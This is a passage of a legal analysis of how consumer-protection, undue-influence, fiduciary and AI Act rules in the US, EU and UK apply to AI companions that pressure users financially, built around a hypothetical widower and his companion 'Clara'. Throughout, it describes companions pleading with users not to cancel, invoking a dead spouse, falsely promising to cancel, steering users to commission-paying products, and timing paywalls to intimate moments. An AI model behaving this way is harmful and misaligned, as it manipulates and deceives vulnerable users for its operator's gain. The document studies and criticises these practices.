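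Undue influence already allows for some of this, because a court can consider dependence that grew within the relationship. DiPaola and Calo add more in their discussion of remedies, where they borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Samuel Bray between harm rules, which punish or compensate for an injury, and power rules, which change the parties' strength beforehand, as bulletproof glass does for a late-night shop at risk of robbery.

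For companions, they suggest letting users pay a higher upfront price instead of a subscription. Daniel would then have no renewal at which Clara could plead with him. Once he had paid, the operator would have less reason to keep the service running, which may be why they also propose a duty to keep supporting features that people become attached to. Neither proposal would remove the commission on the annuity. They also mention labels but doubt these work well, because people who understand how a social machine works still treat it as a social partner.

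In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design*, Claire Boine discusses emotional attachment and how design and free-to-start pricing can foster dependence. Her approach draws attention to the months before a sale, when the user pays nothing and a court has no transaction to examine. Fraser and colleagues stress that an emotionally significant relationship with a chatbot isn't inherently unhealthy, and many users value it. So a claimant couldn't rely on attachment alone and would have to show that the operator had used it unfairly.

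### Undue influence without a relationship

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), argue that undue influence is the most promising existing doctrine for curbing dark patterns. In two large experiments, they found that these designs were very effective, especially on less educated Americans, and that subtle ones worked best because aggressive ones provoked a backlash. They concede that applying undue influence to dark patterns "would amount to an extension of the doctrine", since courts usually look for a special relationship and a website has none with its customers.

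In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Hila Keren welcomes the extension but sees a further obstacle. Courts have reserved the doctrine for cases of extreme vulnerability, as if ordinary people could always look after themselves. Yet companies profit from the moderate weaknesses that everyone shares.

A companion fits the existing doctrine better than a cookie banner does, because the user has a relationship with it. Luguri and Strahilevitz have to argue that undue influence can apply without one. Their proposal would therefore help Daniel most with the annual plan, where his trust is least relevant and the pressure came as he was trying to cancel. The objection is that a court might then have to reopen any purchase made through a high-pressure screen. Lord Nicholls kept the requirement of a suspicious transaction to avoid that kind of result.

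### A duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want companion providers to owe a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that specific rules address known dangers but not the power that companies gain by controlling intimacy. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, in work summarised by The Regulatory Review, would use product liability to establish a duty of care, so that injured users could claim for defective design or a failure to warn.

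Such a duty would apply before any sale and wouldn't depend on showing that a particular purchase was suspicious. An operator that knew its companion pleaded with bereaved users would have to act. But ordinary negligence law limits recovery for purely financial losses, so a duty modelled on it might help a user who had a breakdown and do little for one who bought a poor annuity. A legislature would have to say expressly that the duty covers financial losses.

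Companies would object that they couldn't tell how much liability they faced. Fraser and colleagues take this objection seriously, and describe how the UK set out to impose a broad duty on online platforms but, under similar pressure, ended up with fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. They would use familiar limits such as reasonableness, along with guidance that regulators and industry develop together, but completing a checklist would not prove that a company had met its duty. They leave a full theory of the duty to later work.

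### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would address the commissions more directly. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed more than a decade ago that digital platforms should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty that would stop companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company whose directors answer to shareholders can't be loyal to users whose attention it sells.

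Marks thinks the original proposal failed because platforms lacked the defined purpose, real delegation by the user, and vulnerability based on trust that fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which creates those conditions. In this account, what a system tells the user can even create the duty, and the company that deployed the system is responsible. The duty of loyalty would prohibit self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Marks believes courts could start applying this duty now, without legislation.

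Daniel would then not have to prove that Clara had overcome his will or that the annuity was a bad purchase. In English law, a fiduciary who takes a secret commission must hand it over to the person they serve. At the invented rate of 5%, Daniel could claim the operator's $1,250 commission and still keep the annuity. An operator that expected to lose its commissions would have little reason to seek them.

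Courts may be slower to find a duty of loyalty than Marks hopes. In August 2025, in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took undisclosed commissions from lenders owed those customers no such duty. The dealers were selling cars for their own profit, and their customers' trust didn't change that. Clara's operator would say that it too is just selling a product. Daniel could answer that no dealer had offered to be the customer's closest friend. But Marks limits the duty to what the system undertook to do, and an offer of friendship isn't obviously an undertaking to advise on annuities.

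The annual plan raises a different problem, because the operator's interest in renewal conflicts with Daniel's whenever he would be better off leaving. A duty that forbade every such conflict would forbid subscriptions. Doctors and lawyers face a similar conflict when they charge the people they serve, but it is manageable because the client can see the fee and they may not use the client's dependence to extract it. The same rule would let the operator state its price and ask Daniel whether he wants another year, but would require it to stop Clara from begging him to renew.

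## American enforcement against manipulative sales design

The FTC can challenge Clara's pleading based on its effect on all the operator's users, without proving that it made Daniel renew. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair even if the company has told no lies, so unfairness is the more natural charge against a companion that begs its user to stay.

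### The unfairness test

The FTC once used this power rather freely. In the 1970s it pursued practices that it thought offended public policy, until Congress objected, and a later FTC account of the episode calls this a misuse of the power. In 1994 Congress wrote a narrower test into the Act. Under the text quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), the FTC has "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions:

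1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

The conditions come from a letter that the FTC (1980) sent to two senators, which is still the best guide to what they mean.

Injury usually means lost money. A small loss can be substantial if many people suffer it, so charging several thousand users $120 each for something they didn't want could qualify. Distress alone ordinarily isn't enough. In a footnote, the FTC said emotional effects might count in an extreme case where they come with clear tangible harm, and compared this to debt collectors' harassing late-night calls. The FTC therefore mostly can't act against a companion that makes people feel miserable about leaving but costs them nothing.

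On the second condition, the FTC normally expects buyers to compare what is on offer and reject what they don't like. It intervenes when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Some of its examples involve physical obstacles. One company's servicemen took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners paid for parts or repairs. At an Arthur Murray dance studio, teams of salesmen kept up an emotional pitch and wouldn't let customers leave the room until they had signed.

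The FTC also listed "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer. Unlike courts of equity, it didn't require a relationship of trust. It admitted that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". In the cancer case, it banned the advertisements outright instead of relying on fuller disclosure, partly because the patients were so susceptible. Anyone who doubts that labels can protect a user attached to an AI companion could cite that decision, although those advertisements were also false.

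The third condition requires the FTC to weigh the injury against the practice's benefits and the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and lost innovation.

The court-made doctrine of undue influence may still help the FTC. Since 1994 the agency has been able to use established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, though not as its main reason. Courts across the country have applied the doctrine for generations, which makes it well-established policy. The FTC could cite it to show that pressure on a dependent person is a recognised harm, but it would still have to prove all three conditions for unfairness.

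### The law on subscriptions

Most subscriptions renew automatically, which makes them "negative options", meaning that the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to be charged. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) is the main federal statute on such arrangements online. It requires a seller to disclose all material terms before taking the customer's billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

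ROSCA also makes it much easier for the FTC to obtain money from companies. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its general power to seek injunctions to go straight to court for refunds. If unfair conduct breaks no specific rule, the FTC must now usually win an administrative order first, then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek refunds and civil penalties in its first lawsuit.

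The Act doesn't define a "simple" way to cancel. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of its economic effects. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that the ruling was entirely procedural, which leaves the FTC free to try again. The decision revived a 1973 rule that covers only plans like book-of-the-month clubs. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that just 25 sellers were subject to it.

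The FTC restarted its rulemaking on negative options in March 2026. Its notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), reports that complaints about negative options of all kinds rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. The FTC has so far only asked for public comments, which the law firm BCLP calls the start of a "years-long process".

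Companies still have other laws to follow in the meantime. Roughly 30 states have acted on subscriptions, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on October 1, 2026, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett had reported it would in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (2026). The FTC also continues to use ROSCA. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) describes a suit the agency filed with Utah and Nevada on October 2, partly over a contact lens retailer's failure to explain how to cancel automatic refills.

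### Confusing buttons and long exits

The largest of these cases ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime membership, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and up to $1.5 billion for customers (Alston & Bird, 2025). The FTC had sued under section 5 and ROSCA, alleging that some purchase buttons didn't make clear that they also enrolled the customer in Prime. To leave, members had to work through several pages in a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War (Fortune, 2025). Amazon settled on the second day of trial and admitted no wrongdoing, but the judge had already ruled that it had broken ROSCA in some respects.

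In the Prime case, customers had to decline membership by pressing a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). This wording comes close to emotional pressure because it makes refusal feel foolish. The settlement requires Amazon to offer a plain button for declining. But the FTC had much stronger complaints about hidden terms and never had to show that the wording was unlawful by itself.

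Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds, separate from a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The FTC alleged that badly arranged buttons led players to buy items by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview a costume. It also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC treated both practices as unfair. The case involved single purchases rather than subscriptions, which suggests that the FTC could also act against a companion app that charges for virtual gifts without clear consent.

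In 2022, the internet phone company Vonage agreed to refund $100 million. According to the FTC, customers could sign up online but had to cancel by telephone, through an agent whose job was to keep them. The agents were hard to reach, and some customers faced unexpected fees for leaving. Of the three cases, this one is the most similar to a farewell conversation with a companion, but the FTC objected to making customers go through an agent at all.

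The customers in these cases didn't understand that they were buying something, or had trouble cancelling. Daniel knows what the annual plan costs and can cancel it at any time, so the cases don't easily apply to him.

### Invented romantic interest

The FTC's cases against dating sites are closer to Daniel's, because the sites used the appearance of affection to sell subscriptions.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Legal theory | Result |
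|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating | New users received messages from apparently interested people nearby, and had to pay to answer. The senders were almost always computer-generated profiles. | Deception, plus ROSCA for unauthorised renewals | $616,165 in 2014 |
| Ashley Madison | The site used fake profiles of women to turn men into paying members. | Deception, alongside claims about a huge data breach | About $1.6 million to the FTC and states in 2016 |
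| Match | The company told non-subscribers that someone had written to them, although it had already flagged the sender as a likely fraud. | Deception and unfairness | The court dismissed these claims in 2022, and Match paid $14 million in 2025 over other practices |

JDI called its invented profiles "Virtual Cupids". The only sign that a profile was fake was a small icon, which the FTC thought users were unlikely to notice, let alone understand. In Match's case, the FTC counted nearly 500,000 people who subscribed within a day of receiving an advertisement about a message from a suspected fraudster. It also alleged that Match held such messages back from paying subscribers until it had checked them, while still using them to attract new subscribers.

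The FTC has since brought a similar claim against a company outside the dating industry. In September 2025 the government sued Iconic Hearts, which runs the anonymous messaging app Sendit. The complaint alleges that the app sent users provocative messages that no real person had written, then sold them memberships that were supposed to reveal the sender.

Some companion apps follow much the same sales sequence as JDI did. The user receives a message that seems to express personal interest, wants to respond or see more, and is then asked to pay. One example is the blurred selfie on Replika that Claire Boine described. In each case, the company's software produces the affection, and the company earns money when the user acts on it.

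But the people who paid JDI believed that somebody nearby wanted to meet them. Daniel knows that Clara is software, and her operator presumably makes this much plainer than JDI's icon did. He also gets what he pays for, since Clara will still be there tomorrow night, whereas JDI's customers paid to reach someone who didn't exist. A deception case about Clara would therefore need a different falsehood, such as an invented deadline for saving her memories. The dating cases would fit almost exactly if a character told a confused user that she was a real woman, as the Meta chatbot told Thongbue Wongbandue, and the user then paid to keep talking to her.

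Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post, may protect a companion operator less than it protected Match. The judge used it to dismiss the FTC's claims about the suspicious messages, which scammers had written. Clara's operator runs the model that writes her messages, so it would have more trouble attributing them to someone else. Courts haven't settled how section 230 applies to AI-generated text, and an operator would have a better argument if another user had written the character.

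### Clara's plea

If Clara's operator states the price clearly, Daniel agrees to pay it, and the cancel button works at once, the operator has probably complied with ROSCA, whatever Clara says in the chat. Daniel doesn't need her permission to leave. He may have told her he was leaving only because it seemed rude to disappear. Many people in the farewell experiment likewise took care to be polite to a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes.

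ROSCA would matter more if the operator made Clara part of the cancellation process. If the cancel button opened a conversation with her and Daniel had to refuse her three times, it would be hard to call the mechanism simple. Clara might also say "I'll take care of it" and leave the subscription running. A language model can easily produce that promise even if the operator never connected it to the billing system, and Daniel might not discover that he was still subscribed until the next charge.

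The FTC has considered rules on what the trade calls "saves", the offers companies make to customers who are trying to cancel. In 2023 it proposed requiring sellers to ask customers whether they wanted to hear a save before making one, but it dropped this requirement from the final click-to-cancel rule. In its 2026 notice, the FTC asks whether saves are unfair or deceptive, how often customers accept them, and how much longer it takes to cancel after declining one. California already lets companies make saves online if a cancel button stays on the screen throughout.

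A discount gives the customer something and may be the best deal available, whereas Clara offers Daniel only relief from guilt. The notice's question refers to "discounts or other incentives", so a rule written around those words might not cover her plea. The California approach would help him slightly more, because he could see the button to leave while she was talking, but he already has no trouble finding it.

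An unfairness case would begin with how much extra users spent. In the imagined experiment described earlier, pleading raised renewals from 8% to 11%. If a million users faced the same choice, they would buy 30,000 extra annual plans for $3.6 million. The sum is large enough, but the FTC would need to show that these people were worse off, and some may be glad they stayed. Records of what they did next would help. If most of them stopped opening the app within a month or asked for refunds, they had probably bought something they didn't want.

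The operator's best defence is that Daniel could have avoided the loss by ignoring Clara and pressing the button. In the farewell experiment, three quarters of those who replied to the chatbot repeated that they were leaving. But the FTC doesn't have to show that a practice works on everyone. Courts ask whether consumers had a free and informed choice. Daniel's was informed, so the dispute would be about whether it was free. The FTC could argue that the operator spent eight months building his attachment to Clara and then used it to deter him from pressing the button. The FTC's case would be stronger if the operator's records identified him as a lonely widower and Clara mentioned his wife.

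The defence is weakest on benefits to consumers. Users value a companion's warmth and would lose a lot under a rule against warm companions, but the operator could keep the warmth and have Clara say a friendly goodbye whenever a user wants to cancel. Flourish, the one app in the farewell study that produced no manipulative replies, suggests that this is feasible. The remedy is also cheap, which matters because the FTC has to take its cost into account.

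Emotional pressure can be a dark pattern even if the cancel button works, as long as it leads people to renew when they otherwise wouldn't, but that label has no legal force under section 5 of the FTC Act. A single "I'll miss you" would probably be lawful. A company that adopted repeated pleading after seeing that it raised renewals among bereaved users would be at real risk, and the Arthur Murray case would help the FTC because it also involved emotional selling. However, Arthur Murray's salesmen kept people in the room. None of the cases described here rests on emotional pressure that the customer was free to walk away from, so the FTC would be asking a court to go further than those cases did.

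### Complaints about companion operators

In January 2025 three organisations sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Luka, which runs Replika. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that they accused Luka of deceptive marketing, faked testimonials and manipulative tactics that exploited users' vulnerabilities to sell upgrades. The complaint also described prompts to upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

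These allegations would be easier for the FTC to use than a general objection to attachment. A fake testimonial is deceptive under well-established law. The timing of an upgrade prompt raises a newer question, but an investigator could answer it by checking the app's records to see whether prompts appear more often when a conversation turns intimate. The FTC does not appear to have announced a case against Luka. Anyone can file such a complaint, the agency has no duty to act on it, and its investigations are usually confidential until it sues or settles.

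In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and more than 20 other groups asked the FTC and state officials to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Their main concerns were false credentials and promises of confidentiality, which matter commercially because they encourage users to disclose more.

States can bring their own cases under consumer laws that are often broader than section 5. Utah has sued Snap and Kentucky has sued Character.AI over how the companies designed their products to hold users' attention, though both suits are mainly about children and neither centres on what users spent. Kentucky can still enforce its consumer law despite Character.AI's bankruptcy, but it would have to collect any penalty alongside the company's other creditors.

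### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. One question was how the companies "monetize user engagement".

PPC Land reports that the full orders required the companies to list every source of revenue, including subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and data sharing, and to give monthly revenue and profit by age group. The companies also had to explain any link between revenue and how often or how long people chat, and describe their A/B tests. If a company had tested whether sadder goodbyes from its chatbot increased subscription renewals, its answers should include the results.

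However, the list of companies limits what the study can show about selling. It omits all five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues, including Replika and Nomi. Character Technologies is the only recipient whose main business is companion-style characters, and most of the others are large firms with many other sources of revenue. The FTC may therefore learn a good deal about engagement at Meta but very little about how small operators sell annual plans.

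The FTC's figures would also not show users like Daniel separately, because its orders put everyone aged 25 or older in one group. The agency's main concern was children and teenagers. In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), one from each party, asked it to look specifically at older adults and people with disabilities. They pointed out that the resolution authorising the study had named the elderly as a vulnerable group. Their letter discusses confusion, isolation and fraud by outsiders, but not sales by the companion's operator.

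The study was still unfinished in June 2026, when the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, discussed it in an interview. In *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, Miller and Swift (2026) call it "forthcoming" and report that it will inform the agency's enforcement, though Ferguson signalled a cautious approach at first. The FTC does not appear to have published it since. When it does, it will combine or anonymise any confidential answers, so the public may learn that companies tested ways to keep users from leaving, but not which companies did.

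## European and British rules on pressure and manipulation

European Union law restricts sales pressure even without a locked door or a hidden cancel button, so it fits Clara's pleading better than the American cases do. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires every EU country to ban misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. It applies to whatever a business does to promote, sell or supply a product, before, during and after the sale. Its definition of "product", as amended, expressly includes digital services, such as a companion app.

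### Undue influence as a kind of pressure

A practice is aggressive only if the business uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. This must significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or be likely to, and so lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Keeping a subscription counts as a decision.

Undue influence here means "exploiting a position of power" over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The business need not use or threaten force. A court or regulator must consider the timing and persistence of the practice, any abusive language, and any onerous barriers to ending the contract. It must also consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

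Suppose Daniel lived in Dublin. Clara pleaded as he was about to cancel, and her memory store records his wife's death. If she mentioned his wife, the operator would have to argue that it wasn't aware of what its own software had stored. It could also point out that Daniel's decision was informed, since he knew the price and what he would get for it.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with a similar argument in *Orange Polska* (2019). A Polish phone company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, because customers could have read the terms beforehand. But it could become aggressive if the courier's behaviour made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking. One of the Court's examples was a courier who says he will get a bad appraisal from his employer if the customer doesn't sign.

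That courier does not lie about the contract, and the customer can close the door. The pressure comes from pity, as it does when Clara says how much she would miss Daniel. The Court said only that such conduct may be aggressive and left national courts to judge the facts, but the courier's conduct is closer to Clara's plea than anything in the FTC's cases. A single conversation could also count as a commercial practice, since the Court held in *UPC Magyarország* (2015) that giving wrong information to one customer did.

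### How this differs from the common-law doctrine

At common law, a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation can be enough to presume undue influence, even if nobody applied pressure. The European definition requires pressure, but the transaction need not be suspicious. This reverses the ranking of Daniel's claims by strength. The $120 annual plan was one of his weakest claims at common law because the purchase was so ordinary, but it is his strongest under the Directive. If he trusted Clara and she gently encouraged him to buy the annuity, the Directive's rule on aggressive practices may not apply.

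The two rules also differ in purpose. A common-law court decides whether to undo one person's transaction. Under the Directive, a court or regulator can order a company to stop a practice, or forbid one that is about to start, without proof that anyone lost money or that the company meant harm. If a regulator learned that Clara's operator was about to give every user the model that pleads, it could act before anyone renewed.

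The contract may well remain valid after such an order. The Directive leaves the validity of contracts to other law, and the Court of Justice confirmed in *Pereničová* (2012) that an unfair practice doesn't by itself make a contract invalid. Since 2022, however, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Daniel may not need these remedies if he acts quickly, because European consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

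### Average and vulnerable consumers

Courts normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Such a person seems unlikely to buy a year's subscription to avoid hurting a chatbot's feelings, but the test isn't statistical, so a judge can decide what the typical reaction would be without a survey.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. Italy's competition authority had objected to a lender that sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court held that offering the two products together wasn't automatically aggressive or unfair. Once the authority had found the practice unfair, however, it could require a reasonable interval between the two contracts, unless something less burdensome would work equally well. A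 regulator could use the same remedy to put several days between an AI companion's recommendation and a large purchase.

The Directive has a separate test for practices likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the business could reasonably have foreseen this, a court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The list doesn't include grief or loneliness. In 2021 the European Commission issued guidance that treats vulnerability more broadly, as something that depends on a person's situation, but the guidance doesn't bind courts. An operator that advertised specifically to widowed people would face a simpler rule, because a court judges a practice directed at a group by its effect on the group's average member.

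### Hidden motives and the blacklist

A business also breaks the rules if it fails to disclose a commercial intent that isn't apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to change the consumer's decision. For Clara's supplement, the result would probably be similar to that under American disclosure law. The Directive expressly covers deception about the motives for a practice. If Clara says she is recommending the supplement only because she worries about Daniel, while the operator earns a commission, she may mislead him even if the supplement works.

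The Directive's annex lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. National authorities must assess all other practices case by case, according to European Commission guidance. One of the listed practices is falsely creating the impression that a trader isn't acting for business purposes. A companion that says "I'm not selling you anything, I'm just your friend" while it promotes a sponsor's product comes close to doing this. The operator could reply that Daniel knows he is using a commercial app. That is a good answer when Clara promotes her own subscription, but it is weaker when she promotes another company's pills.

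The blacklist also bans explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. "I will disappear if you leave" is similar, since it also makes the customer responsible for someone else's fate. But the trader is the operator, and Clara has no job or livelihood to lose. Leaving also isn't quite the same as refusing to buy, unless Clara makes the appeal when a payment is due. One could argue that the rule exists to stop sellers from exploiting pity and that a threat to somebody's existence is worse than a threat to their job. A court would probably still read the item narrowly, because it bans the practice regardless of its effect and the Directive lets only legislators change the list.

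The sentence could still be illegal under the ordinary rules on misleading or aggressive practices, depending on whether it is true and how Clara uses it:

| What Clara says as Daniel is about to cancel | Likely result under the Directive |
|---|---|
| "The people who make me will lose their jobs if you don't renew" | Blacklisted, even if true |
| "I will disappear if you leave", although the operator keeps her on file in case he returns | Probably misleading |
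| "If you cancel, the company will delete me after 30 days", said once and true | Probably lawful, and useful to know |
| "I will disappear if you leave", repeated after he has said no, with a reminder of how he lost his wife | Probably aggressive, even if true |

The operator might describe the second statement as obvious exaggeration, which the Directive allows in advertising. That argument is less convincing because companies do delete companions.

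### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the EU rules on unfair selling when it left the EU, then replaced them with a revised version in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. That part of the Act took effect in April 2025. It uses nearly the same definition of undue influence, and its list of banned practices includes telling consumers that the trader's livelihood is at risk if they don't buy.

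The British Act would help Daniel more in one respect, because its definition of vulnerability covers people's circumstances as well as their age, health or credulity. That wording easily includes a recent bereavement. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can decide without suing first that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

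Under rules that date from 2014, British consumers can also generally cancel a purchase themselves within 90 days and recover all or part of the price if an aggressive practice was a significant factor in their decision to buy. Daniel wouldn't have to prove that he trusted Clara or that an annual plan called for explanation. The Act's separate subscription rules, which the government scheduled to start later, require reminders before renewals, a straightforward way to cancel, and a new cooling-off period when an annual plan renews.

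### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. Either ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

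In a 2026 joint report on the Commission's guidelines on the bans, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique (a French university's law clinic) and BEUC (the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations) interpret "purposefully" as referring to the product's intended use, not to what its developer was thinking. On their reading, the company must also install safeguards against the product drifting into manipulation. An operator therefore couldn't escape the bans merely by showing that its companion learned to plead through training and that nobody wrote the plea.

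The harm requirement is the bigger obstacle. The guidelines count financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, but the harm must be significant. A $120 subscription surely isn't significant harm, at least for one person, but losing most of one's savings to an unsuitable annuity could be. The guidelines give examples of companions that meet this threshold and companions that don't. According to the clinic and BEUC, the difference is whether the companion creates dependency and addiction that could lead users to harm themselves or others. They object that this tolerates manipulation up to a certain level.

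The ban on exploiting vulnerability has another gap, since under the guidelines it doesn't cover loneliness or grief. The ban could cover Daniel because of his age, but his lawyers would have to show that Clara exploited a weakness that came from his being 68, not from his being widowed. In many cases, the ban therefore doesn't cover the weakness that makes someone want a companion.

Krook (2025) accepts in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent much of the harm from long conversations with chatbots. Each exchange can look insignificant while the series worsens a user's state of mind. Teo and colleagues likewise argue that the Act is poorly suited to harms that develop slowly, within a relationship and without clear intent. The consumer rules avoid much of this difficulty, at least for sales, because a regulator can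 act on a single purchase decision without proving significant harm.

### Tests of three companions

The clinic and BEUC also tested three chatbots over six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026, with a different invented user for each. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and used Replika. "Maya" sought help with her mental health and a violent relationship from a therapist character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. The testers talked to the chatbots for about 30 minutes at a time and followed no script, so that the conversations would feel natural.

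Replika put the most commercial pressure on its user. It promoted the paid version from the start and reserved voice messages, selfies and sexual content for paying users. The prompts to pay became more frequent when the conversation grew emotional or sexual. The character seemed to have no information about these prompts, so the sales pitch came from the app rather than the companion. Replika also began romantic scenes unprompted, even though the tester had left it in "friend" mode.

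When the tester asked Replika about health, it gave a disclaimer, then recommended particular brands of supplements and medicines. The report doesn't suggest that any manufacturer paid for this. But it shows that a companion on the market will name specific health products to a user who trusts it, and a commission would give the operator a reason to influence which products it names.

Character.AI put less direct pressure on Maya to spend, though it emailed her after an absence to bring her back. Its therapist character promised her confidentiality and did not reliably direct her to outside help, even when she described violence. My AI seldom mentioned its paid plan, refused romance and referred Anna to professionals for medical and financial advice. However, Snapchat pins My AI to the top of the chat list like a friend, and its privacy policy allows the company to use these conversations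 for advertising.

These results don't rank the three products fairly, because each invented user used only one chatbot. My AI may have been more careful because Anna was a child, and Replika may have become romantic partly because Mark wanted a girlfriend. The tests are evidence of what these apps can do, but without a script or a count of incidents, nobody can say how often an ordinary user would see the same thing.

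The clinic and BEUC conclude that European law protects users of companions poorly. Their criticism of the AI Act's threshold is convincing. They are less persuasive in arguing that the Directive is outdated because the average consumer is an unrealistic standard and the rules don't reach manipulative design. The Directive covers any "course of conduct" connected with a sale, which is broad enough to include a paywall that appears at an intimate moment. Their report concentrates on misleading marketing and gives little attention to aggressive practices, even though the rules on aggressive practices require authorities to consider timing, which was the most troubling part of Replika's prompts. The Directive's main weakness may be that no authority has yet applied it to a case like this.

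### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and neither has taken a position. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the regulation enters into force. The most detailed account of the proposal so far is the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

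The most useful change for Daniel is to the definition of vulnerability, which would list any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This could include grief. At present, such a misfortune matters mainly as a factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive.

A new general ban would forbid businesses to design or operate online interfaces in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". Unlike undue influence, it wouldn't require a position of power. It should clearly cover upgrade prompts and confusing cancellation screens. It is less clear whether a companion's own words are part of the interface, since an operator could call them content. They probably are, because users operate a companion app through conversation. Before the proposal was published, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that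 specific designs would also be blacklisted. The proposal would let the Commission add more without a new law.

Several of the narrower rules would affect how companions make money:

- **In-app currency.** Apps would have to show what an item costs in real money, so a user would see the price of a virtual gift in euros as well as coins.
- **Advertising.** Businesses could not target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, which includes health data. What Daniel tells Clara about his insomnia might qualify. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but this is missing from the article on advertising.
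- **Influencers.** Each paid promotion would need a label reading "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The definition covers traders who use their popularity with an audience, which doesn't describe a private companion like Clara very well. A famous character that chats with millions of people might come closer.

According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal's bans would cover AI chatbots as well as social media. Consumer groups had wanted a more basic change. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked the EU to redefine the average consumer so that the standard reflects how vulnerable everyone can be online. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of people's time. She welcomes the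 new prohibitions but complains that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The same complaint would apply to any rule that relied on Daniel to switch off a feature he had become attached to.

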